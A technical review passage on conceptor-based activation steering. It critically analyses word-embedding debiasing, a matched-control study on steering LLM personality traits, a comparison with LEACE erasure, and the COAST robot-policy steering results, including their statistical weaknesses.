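They also combined a gender conceptor with a race conceptor using AND, then applied the complement. On five tests of combined race and gender bias, the average fell from 0.673 to 0.434, compared with 0.613 for the gender conceptor alone and 0.635 for the race conceptor alone. But the published scores of the two single conceptors are identical on all five tests and average 0.635, so the gender row is probably a copying error. The combined version barely changed gender bias on its own, leaving it at 0.591. That fits the algebra, because the complement of an AND mainly weakens directions that the two conceptors share. To remove both biases, one would combine the conceptors with OR before taking the complement.

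Neither group subtracted a mean before fitting, so the complement probably also shrinks the offset that all words share. Shrinking that offset changes every similarity score, even between words unrelated to gender. Karve and colleagues cite earlier work that fitted a conceptor to an entire vocabulary and found that its complement improved word vectors in general. Part of the reduction in bias could therefore come from this general effect, and fitting the conceptor to words unrelated to gender would show how much.

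### A complement centred on the trait

The same question about the matrix arises in steering. Razdan and Balamurugan studied the three models from their rerun of the word tasks, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their seven traits were sycophancy, hallucination, evil, impoliteness, optimism, apathy and humour. For each trait, five instructions that elicit it and twenty questions give 100 prompts. One of the sycophancy instructions, for instance, tells the model to please the user even at the expense of accuracy. The model answers each prompt, and the average of the residual stream over up to 50 generated tokens gives one activation vector. The researchers subtract the mean m of the 100 vectors, fit C to what remains, and steer with

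h' = m + β(I − C)(h − m)

The complement shrinks an activation's deviation from m, and the gain β enlarges it again. Which of the two wins depends on the direction. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the complement's factor is

1 − λ/(λ + α⁻²) = 1/(1 + α²λ)

so the whole map multiplies the deviation by

β/(1 + α²λ)

A direction shrinks only if α²λ is greater than β − 1. At α = 0.05 and β = 2, λ must be above 400, which corresponds to a typical deviation of more than 20. None of the 21 combinations of model and trait came close to this threshold. The next table gives the largest value in each model, with λ calculated from the reported factors.

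| Model | Largest factor of C | Corresponding λ | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.170 | 82 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.087 | 38 | 1.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002 | 0.8 | 2.00 |

Every map therefore enlarges deviations in every direction, although its formula contains a matrix designed to shrink them. The gain is exactly 2 in directions where the examples do not vary. With 100 centred examples, these directions make up at least 1,437 of the smaller Qwen model's 1,536 dimensions and 3,997 of Llama's 4,096.

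Razdan and Balamurugan took α = 0.05 and β = 2 from the GPT-J word tasks, where Postmus and Abreu had used them with C itself rather than its complement, so the settings were not chosen for suppression. The activations also differ, because subtracting the examples' own mean removes what is usually the largest eigenvalue, and averaging over 50 tokens evens out much of the remaining variation. As a result, an aperture that was selective on GPT-J has almost no effect here.

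### What is left without the matrix

If C is close to zero, the map is nearly

h' = m + β(h − m) = β(h − (1 − 1/β)m)

At β = 2 this is 2(h − ½m), where m is the trait's plain mean. Layer normalisation removes the factor of 2, so the next layer receives the same input as under additive steering with m at strength −½. However, what later layers add counts for half as much, because it is added to a vector twice as large.

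So at these settings, conceptor steering is close to the simplest form of vector addition, and it has the plain mean's known defect, the shared offset. The earlier made-up example shows what the matrix does as the aperture widens. Cheerful activations again have mean (10, 5) and variance 1. The aim is to make the neutral activation, (9, 1), less cheerful, with β = 2.

| Edit | Result | Mood ÷ offset |
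|---|---|---|
| None | (9, 1) | 0.11 |
| Subtract half the plain mean | (4, −1.5) | −0.38 |
| Map without C | (8, −3) | −0.38 |
| Map with C, α = 0.05 | (8.0, −3.0) | −0.37 |
| Map with C, α = 1 | (9, 1) | 0.11 |
| Map with C, α = 2 | (9.6, 3.4) | 0.35 |

At α = 0.05 the matrix changes almost nothing. At α = 1 it exactly cancels the gain, so the activation doesn't change. At α = 2 it makes the activation more cheerful by shrinking its deviation from the cheerful mean. So when a map is centred on the trait, the gain pushes the activation away from the trait, and the matrix counteracts that push.

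### The matched control

Comparing a steered model with an unsteered one cannot separate these contributions, because the steered model differs in its centre, its gain and its matrix all at once. Razdan and Balamurugan therefore compared the full map with a control that only lacks C:

h' = m + β(h − m)

The control uses the same mean, gain, layer, prompts and random seeds. For the same activation, the two outputs differ by −βC(h − m), the matrix's correction.

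They first measured this correction without generating text. They fitted m and C to 80 of the 100 activations, applied both maps to the remaining 20, which came from other questions, and repeated this until every question had been held out once. They then divided the typical size of the correction by the typical distance the control moves an activation. For the four traits they later tested in generated text, the ratio ranged from 0.093% to 7.815%. On Llama it never exceeded 0.17%.

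A small change to an activation can still change an answer, so they also generated text. The four traits were sycophancy, hallucination, optimism and apathy. Each model answered 20 questions per trait, twice under each of four conditions: no steering, the full map at β = 1, the full map at β = 2, and the control at β = 2. This produced 1,920 answers, including 480 pairs that differ only in whether the map contained C. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait.

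The two texts differed in 285 of the 480 pairs. But the average trait scores differed by less than 6 points in all twelve combinations of model and trait. The differences went in both directions, and every 95% interval included zero. Six of the twelve differences are below, where a negative difference means that the matrix helped to suppress the trait.

| Model | Trait | Size of correction | Difference in trait score | 95% interval |
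|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Sycophancy | 2.3% | 5.25 | −2.00 to 13.25 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Apathy | 1.4% | −3.25 | −10.00 to 3.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sycophancy | 2.2% | −4.75 | −13.00 to 2.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hallucination | 3.4% | 0.75 | −9.25 to 13.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Optimism | 7.8% | −0.25 | −3.75 to 3.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 0.09% | 4.50 | −0.50 to 11.75 |

The largest correction came with almost no difference in score, while the smallest came with one of the largest differences. This looks more like chance than an effect of the matrix. The models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7, so even a tiny shift in probabilities can change one word, and the model then generates every later word from a different text. The 285 differing pairs are therefore weak evidence of a change in behaviour. A random matrix of the same size might have changed about as many texts,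 but the study did not test one.

These results do not prove that the full map and the control are equivalent, because an interval that includes zero may also include effects that matter. For hallucination on the larger Qwen model, the data are compatible with the matrix lowering the score by 9 points or raising it by 13. Showing equivalence would require deciding in advance how small a difference is negligible, then collecting enough answers for the whole interval to fall within that margin. Twenty questions per trait are too few for a margin of, for example, 3 points in most of these combinations. The data do rule out a large and consistent benefit from the matrix, at least for these traits and settings.

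### How far to trust the scores

Both evaluators were language models, and no human checked their scores. Razdan and Balamurugan had a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, score 240 of the answers. The two evaluators agreed well on the traits in individual answers, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They agreed much less on the quantity of interest, the difference between the full map and the control. For sycophancy on the smaller Qwen model, the matrix's effect was +18 points by Gemini's scores and −10 by DeepSeek's. Each of those figures rests on only five pairs, but the averages over all twelve combinations also had opposite signs, +2.50 for Gemini and −2.75 for DeepSeek.

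The first coherence scores had a flaw too. Gemini was told to ignore factual correctness but also to reserve the top mark for answers without hallucinations, which is a problem because hallucination is one of the traits. The researchers had DeepSeek rescore all 960 answers from the full map and the control at β = 2 with corrected instructions. The matrix's effect on coherence ranged from −2.1 to 1.9 points, and every interval again included zero. However, 872 answers received a perfect 100, so a modest difference in quality could hardly show up in the scores. The scoring was also slightly noisy, since two pairs of identical texts received scores 10 and 20 points apart.

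The choice of traits and models also limits the result. Razdan and Balamurugan picked these four traits because they had responded differently from one another in an earlier run, so the four are not a random sample of the seven or of personality traits in general. The models come from two families and have at most 8 billion parameters.

### Wider apertures

A larger aperture gives the matrix more influence. Razdan and Balamurugan recalculated the maps for seven apertures while keeping β at 2.

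| α | Smallest gain | Maps that shrink any direction (of 21) | Size of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 1.90 | 0 | 0.02–2% |
| 0.05 | 1.66 | 0 | 0.09–8% |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 0 | 0.4–25% |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 4 | 1.5–55% |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 14 | 8–94% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 14 | 25–116% |
| 2 | 0.006 | 21 | 53–130% |

At α = 0.5, all 14 Qwen maps shrink at least one direction, but the seven Llama maps need α = 2 to do so, because Llama's activations vary much less at the relevant layer. A fair comparison across models would therefore set the aperture relative to the size of the eigenvalues. Directions outside the span of the examples keep a gain of 2 at every aperture.

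Razdan and Balamurugan generated no text at these other apertures, so their finding about behaviour applies only to α = 0.05. The matrix could matter a great deal at α = 1, but it might not help. In the made-up example, a wide aperture pulled the activation towards the trait. In a real model, it would do this within the span of the trait examples while pushing the activation away from their mean in all other directions. It is unclear which effect would dominate in the text, and testing this is the most useful next experiment with this map.

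There are also ways to use covariance without multiplying by a conceptor. The study tried one from classical statistics, Fisher's linear discriminant, which computes the added vector as

v ∝ Σ⁻¹(mean with the trait − mean without it)

where Σ is the covariance matrix within the two groups. This turns the vector away from directions in which the examples vary a lot anyway. The researchers gave it the same length as the ordinary difference-in-means vector and compared the two on how far they reduced the trait, multiplied by the coherence of the answers. Fisher's version did better in only 2 of 21 cases. Another covariance-based direction, which looks for where the trait's examples vary more than those of other traits, did better in 1 of 14. These tests used one answer per question and the flawed coherence scores, so they are weak evidence, but they give no sign that covariance improves a single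 added vector.

### Strengthening a trait by replacement

The earlier run covered all seven traits, with answers of up to 200 tokens. It included the uncentred replacement h' = βCh, which was meant to strengthen a trait and scored 0 for coherence with every trait and model. The other edits were meant to suppress traits. Their averages over the seven traits on Llama, using difference-in-means vectors throughout, were as follows.

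| Edit | Coherence |
|---|---|
| None | 83 |
| Subtract the vector at layer 10, strength 1.5 | 82 |
| Subtract the vector at layer 15, strength 1.5 | 80 |
| Subtract the vector at layer 15, strength 3 | 28 |
| Complement map, β = 2 | 82 |
| Complement map, β = 3.9 | 20 |
| Replacement by βCh, β = 1 or 2 | 0 |

Moderate addition also did little harm on the Qwen models, where averages at strength 1.5 were at least 80 for every trait. Strong addition badly damaged Llama's text, as did the complement map at β = 3.9. With C close to zero, that map amounts to subtracting about three quarters of the plain mean and almost quadrupling the result. The same setting did much less damage on the larger Qwen model, where the average was 69.

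The additive runs subtracted the vector, but replacement was supposed to strengthen the trait, so the two are not directly comparable. A fair comparison would have added the vector at the same strengths. Still, a score of 0 in all 42 cases is too extreme for the difference in steering direction to plausibly explain.

No experiment has isolated the cause, but the algebra suggests one. Each conceptor comes from 100 activations, so replacement deletes at least 93% of the directions in the smaller Qwen model and 98% in Llama. Each activation is an average over an answer, which largely cancels the details of individual words. The span that remains therefore describes the style of the answers better than their words. Unlike in the word tasks, later layers also can't recover the lost words from an unedited token.

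The narrow aperture may have made this worse. Llama's centred eigenvalues are at most about 0.8, and leaving the mean in adds only one large direction to R. If these runs also used α = 0.05, C would multiply an activation's component along every other direction by 0.002 or less. Each token's activation would then lie almost entirely along one line, whatever the word, and the model would be unable to write sensible text.

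Replacement need not fail so completely. In the sentiment experiments on Gemma 2, 62% of the replacement settings passed the length test for degenerate output, although that test is lenient. Searching over apertures might have produced readable text here too.

### Shrinking and erasing

One can suppress a trait by shrinking it in the activations or by trying to remove it altogether. A conceptor's complement, I − C, only shrinks it. At a finite aperture, every scaling factor of I − C is above zero, so the map is invertible and the original activations can be recovered. If the complement scales a direction by 0.2, a classifier trained on the edited activations can multiply its weight for that direction by 5 and reach the same decisions as before.

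LEACE, the affine erasure method, instead removes the direction a linear classifier would need to detect the trait. Razdan and Balamurugan compared the two methods on 200 activations per model and trait, half with the trait and half with its opposite. After each edit, they trained a new classifier, or probe, to tell the halves apart and tested it on questions that had not been used to fit either the edit or the probe. Guessing would score 0.5. The last column gives the average squared change to the activations as a share of their variance.

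| Edit | Accuracy of a new probe | Size of change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.893 | 0 |
| Complement, β = 1 | 0.893 | 0.001 |
| LEACE (one direction) | 0.663 | 0.079 |
| INLP (20 directions) | 0.669 | 0.551 |
| Deleting one random direction | 0.893 | 0.021 |
| Deleting 20 random directions | 0.891 | 0.439 |

The complement did not affect the probe, partly because it is invertible and partly because, at α = 0.05, it hardly changed the activations. A wider aperture would change them more, which might make the trait harder for a probe to recover from limited data, but in principle the information would remain. Deleting 20 random directions changed the activations far more than LEACE did but barely affected accuracy, which shows that LEACE and INLP worked by removing the right directions.

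LEACE did not bring accuracy down to chance. Its guarantee covers only the data used to fit it, here 120 activations with thousands of entries each, and some of the difference between the two halves evidently remains in new data. The results were similar when the researchers held out whole instructions instead of questions. Accuracy was then 0.880 after the complement and 0.651 after LEACE.

Neither method's effect on a probe is enough to tell how it changes the model's text, and the researchers generated no text after erasure. A language model's later layers have fixed weights, so they cannot adjust to a shrunken direction as a new probe can. Shrinking a trait could therefore change what the model writes while a probe still detects the trait perfectly. An engineer may not need erasure to change the output, but does need it to keep a new classifier from using someone's gender, and a complement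 does not erase the trait.

In earlier work on bias, Karve and colleagues warned that tests such as WEAT can miss bias that remains after an edit. Invertibility gives a reason to expect this, since gender is still recoverable after the complement is applied. Invertibility also makes the good GLUE scores weaker evidence that the edit removed only bias, because training on each GLUE task can compensate for shrunken directions, whether they carry gender or anything else.

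## Robot policies steered with successes and failures

The largest gains reported for conceptors come from robots. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao and colleagues (2026) used conceptors fitted to a robot's own successes and failures to steer models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. They report that success rates rose by about 20 percentage points in simulation and 40 on a real robot, while adding a vector raised them by only about 5 points in simulation. However, the search for settings favoured conceptors, and the published rates are probably based on fewer attempts than the researchers state.

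### The action expert

A vision-language-action model builds on a network already trained to process images and text. In π0.5, the main model in the study, a smaller second network called the action expert uses what the first network has computed to turn random numbers into a batch of upcoming movements over ten denoising steps. The action expert is an 18-layer transformer whose residual stream has 1,024 entries per token. COAST edits that stream at layer 5 or 11.

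GR00T N1.5 works in a similar way with four denoising steps. π0-FAST instead generates movements one token at a time, as a language model generates text. Miao and colleagues also steered Diffusion Policy, a denoising model without the pretrained language part. Häon and colleagues (2025) had already applied activation steering to robots in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, controlling two such models with activation directions linked to how fast and which way the robot moved.

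### From recorded attempts to a matrix

COAST works as follows.

1. Let the robot attempt a task 15 times. Record the activations at the chosen layer, averaged over the movement tokens.
2. Sort the activations by whether the attempt succeeded.
3. Subtract each set's own mean and fit a conceptor to each set, C_s for successes and C_f for failures.
4. Combine them into C = C_s AND NOT C_f.
5. On new attempts, apply interpolation at every denoising step: h' = (1 − β)h + βCh.

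A "global" version uses one matrix for all denoising steps, and a "per-step" version fits a separate matrix for each.

Centring happens only in the fitting. Step 5 multiplies the raw activation, without subtracting a mean first or adding one back afterwards. If μ is the mean activation, the edit is

h' − h = −β(I − C)μ − β(I − C)(h − μ)

The first term is the same for every activation, so COAST contains a fixed shift. The shift mostly shrinks whatever all activations have in common, which probably has little to do with success.

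Subtracting each set's own mean also removes the difference between the two means, which is the only information vector addition uses. The two methods therefore use different information from the same attempts.

The edit is also small. Most of the best settings had β = 0.1, at which every direction should keep between 90% and 100% of its size. The success and failure conceptors were closely alike, with a similarity of 0.88 at α = 1, where 1 means identical up to scale. If they were identical, AND NOT would multiply every direction by at most a third, and at β = 0.1 the whole map would keep between 90% and 93% of each direction's size.

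The published pseudocode could behave differently, because it uses pseudoinverses in the short formula for AND, which can amplify directions that the operation should remove. This can happen when the successes span only part of the space, as is likely for a task with one or two successful attempts, though rounding errors may prevent it in practice. On LIBERO, one of the simulated task collections, the average factor of C was at most 0.09 at α = 10, so large factors must have been rare there. Miao and colleagues don't report this average for the smaller apertures they mostly used.

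### Success rates in simulation

The study covers three collections of simulated tasks. LIBERO-10 has household tasks with several stages, RoboCasa has kitchen tasks with varying layouts, and MetaWorld has short tasks such as pushing a block. The table gives average success rates, with the global version in the last column.

| Model | Tasks | Unsteered | Added vector | Success conceptor only | Success AND NOT failure |
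|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO-10 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| π0-FAST | LIBERO-10 (nine tasks) | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| π0.5 | RoboCasa (seven) | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| GR00T N1.5 | RoboCasa (seven) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Diffusion Policy | RoboCasa (seven) | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| π0.5 | MetaWorld (ten) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| π0-FAST | MetaWorld (ten) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

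The full conceptor beat the added vector in every row. The per-step version did slightly better on LIBERO with π0.5, at 0.80, and slightly worse with GR00T, at 0.71.

The biggest gains came from models that had not finished training. Miao and colleagues needed a mixture of successes and failures, so they used π0.5 after 2,000 of 30,000 training steps on LIBERO and after 5,000 of 30,000 on MetaWorld. An engineer with a partly trained model would normally continue training it instead of steering it. On RoboCasa, where π0.5 was fully trained, the gain was 15 points.

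### Fifteen attempts or thirty

Miao and colleagues say they chose settings on the 15 fitting attempts and then measured success on 30 new ones. The published rates do not fit this description. With 30 attempts, about half the rates should be odd multiples of 1/30, such as 0.43 or 0.57, but for π0.5 on MetaWorld, all 78 steered rates are multiples of 1/15. On LIBERO, the unsteered rate for each task matches the success count in the fitting attempts. In an appendix table, they also describe the same conceptor results as the best of a sweep with 15 attempts per setting.

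Choosing the settings on the same attempts used to report success could greatly inflate the measured effect. With 15 attempts, a success rate near 50% typically varies by 13 points by chance. On MetaWorld, the global conceptor had nine combinations of aperture and β for each task. If none of them had any effect and their errors were independent, the best of nine would look about 15 points better than no steering. The actual gain over all 26 steered tasks was 23 points. On LIBERO, there were at least 30 combinations, which would produce an apparent gain of about 20 points by chance, and the actual gain was 33. If the settings came from separate attempts, as the researchers say, this inflation does not apply.

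The researchers did not repeat the whole procedure with new fits, so the variation between runs is unknown. The global conceptor passes their significance tests across tasks for every model and task collection, but those tests treat each setting as if the researchers had fixed it in advance.

Another procedure tests only a few settings on the robot because it picks the layer by quota and the aperture by the similarity of C_s and C_f. It achieved 92% to 93% of the full search's success rate while testing 3% to 8% of the combinations. Luck is therefore less likely to explain most of the gain, although the researchers designed the procedure using results from the same experiments.

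### Whether addition had a fair chance

Miao and colleagues tested addition at four strengths, all at one layer, and selected the best strength for each task on the same attempts they report. By the same calculation, chance alone could therefore produce a gain of about 10 points on MetaWorld. Addition gained 10 points with π0.5 and none with π0-FAST, so there is little evidence that the added vector had any effect on MetaWorld.

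The added vector may have been too weak. The researchers scaled it to length 1 and tried strengths up to 1, but didn't report the length of the activations. If an activation has length 50, the added vector can move it by at most 1, while COAST at β = 0.1 can move it by up to 5. No result shows success starting to fall at the highest strength, so a larger one might have worked better.

The third steering method supports this suspicion. It uses a sparse autoencoder to select features that differ between successes and failures, then combines them into one added vector. With strengths up to 2, it gained an average of 11 points across the table's seven rows, compared with 5 for the difference-in-means vector and 19 for COAST. On MetaWorld with π0-FAST, it reached 0.79, close to COAST's 0.82. Part of the gap between conceptors and addition therefore depends on which vector is added and how strongly.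 COAST beat the additive baseline tested here, but the study does not show whether it would beat a well-tuned one.

### The contrast and the matrix

Two ablations help explain where the gain comes from. The first drops the failures and uses C_s alone, which keeps roughly 70% of the average gain. Subtracting the failures added 13 points for π0.5 on LIBERO and MetaWorld, but made almost no difference in three of the other five rows. Miao and colleagues write that the contrastive version consistently does better, but it does not for π0.5 on RoboCasa.

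The second control keeps the conceptor's factors but assigns them to random directions. It is useful because it shrinks activations about as much as COAST does, including the part that all the activations share.

| Method | π0.5, MetaWorld (26 tasks) | GR00T, RoboCasa (seven tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Random directions | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Added vector | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| COAST, global | 0.80 | 0.75 |

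Random directions did not help on average, so general shrinkage probably does not explain the improvement. This is the best evidence in the steering studies that the directions in a conceptor matter. The matched control for personality traits showed no such effect, but it used an aperture at which the matrix did almost nothing.

The results for individual tasks are more mixed. Miao and colleagues list ten of the 26 MetaWorld tasks separately, mostly ones where the unsteered robot did badly. On those ten, the average success rate was 0.36 without steering, 0.61 with random directions and 0.79 with COAST. Random directions achieved more than half of COAST's gain, as one would expect if luck and the choice of settings contributed a lot. On the other 16 tasks, random directions must have lowered success from about 0.71 to 0.51. The added vector beat COAST on two of the ten tasks, pulling a lever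 and inserting a peg from the side.

A simpler control is missing. Setting C to zero leaves h' = (1 − β)h, which would test uniform shrinkage directly.

The researchers also steered with the failures alone, multiplying by (1 − β)I + β(I − C_f), on four tasks where π0-FAST had failed all 16 attempts. The best settings produced 6, 2, 1 and 0 successes out of 16. Six successes are unlikely to be luck if the unsteered success rate is really near zero, but a search over settings could easily produce one or two by chance.

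### Where it helped less

COAST needs both successes and failures from a task. π0-FAST succeeded every time at one LIBERO task, putting cream cheese and butter in a basket, so there were no failures to fit C_f to. On some other tasks, the global conceptor did not improve the success rate even at its best setting. With π0.5 on MetaWorld, the rate stayed at 0.47 for pulling a handle and 0.93 for reaching for a target. With π0-FAST, it stayed at 0.69 for hammering, and the other two versions lowered it to 0.62.

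Miao and colleagues also claim that a conceptor fitted to one task can improve another, because tasks tend to fail in similar ways. Transferred conceptors tended to help more when the two tasks' failure conceptors overlapped more (r = 0.30 on LIBERO and 0.49 on RoboCasa). But some of the published gains are impossible. Putting soup and cream cheese in a basket succeeded 80% of the time without steering, and the reported gain from another task's conceptor is 67 points, which would bring the success rate to 147%. Either the transfer runs had a different baseline or they contain an error, so the experiment needs to be repeated before anyone relies on this claim.

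On the real robot, π0.5 opened a drawer, closed a microwave and put a toy duck in a cabinet, with 15 attempts per task. COAST raised the success rate by 40 points across the 45 attempts. That is about four standard errors, too large to be chance if the researchers fixed the settings beforehand. COAST reached 46% on the microwave task, although the researchers had only one successful attempt to fit it to. They did not test an added vector on the real robot, so the larger of the two headline gains can't be used to compare conceptors with addition.

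### Tests by other groups

In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) tested COAST on a much simpler problem, in which a small network moves through a grid and can reach its goal by an upper or a lower route. They fitted one conceptor to each route and tried to steer the network towards the upper route, then the lower.

| Method | Upper route when steering up | Lower route when steering down |
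|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| COAST | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Policy-gradient vector | 0.82 | 0.83 |

COAST moved both rates towards 0.5, so steering down made the lower route less likely. Shrinking activations in a network without normalisation should have this effect, because smaller activations weaken the network's tendency to favour one route over the other.

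Poupart and colleagues attribute the failure to the data. At the square where the routes split, the network receives the same input whichever route it then takes, so its activations are identical. The activations differ only after the choice, so contrasting the routes captures the consequences of the choice. Their method instead computes how changing the activations would alter the probability of each action, and averages the results into a single vector to add to the activations. Addition worked well here once the vector was derived from the decision rather than its consequences.

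The same problem could affect COAST on robots, since every activation in an attempt is labeled with the final outcome. Directions along which activations are large only in successes may reflect that the robot already holds the mug. The problem should be less severe, though, because the action expert starts from random numbers, so its activations can differ between two attempts even when the camera images are identical.

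*SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared COAST with its own additive method, which also learns from successes and failures. SteerAct picks the sparse autoencoder feature whose changes over time best separate the two outcomes. During a new attempt, it adds or subtracts that feature's direction only when the feature's pattern so far resembles a failure. With π0.5 on nine tasks from the DexJoCo collection, SteerAct had the highest average success of the methods tested. Across all its tests, it raised success by only about 10% of the unsteered rate, so if DexJoCo was typical, COAST's gain there was far below 20 points.

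Timing also mattered in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026), a study of robots that follow spoken or written directions through a building. When an operator saw the robot take a wrong turn or get stuck in a loop, the system added a mean activation vector at one layer. Success over about 40 real-world trials rose from 37.2% to 74.4%. Some of that gain may come from giving the steered robot a second chance, which the unsteered robot did not get.
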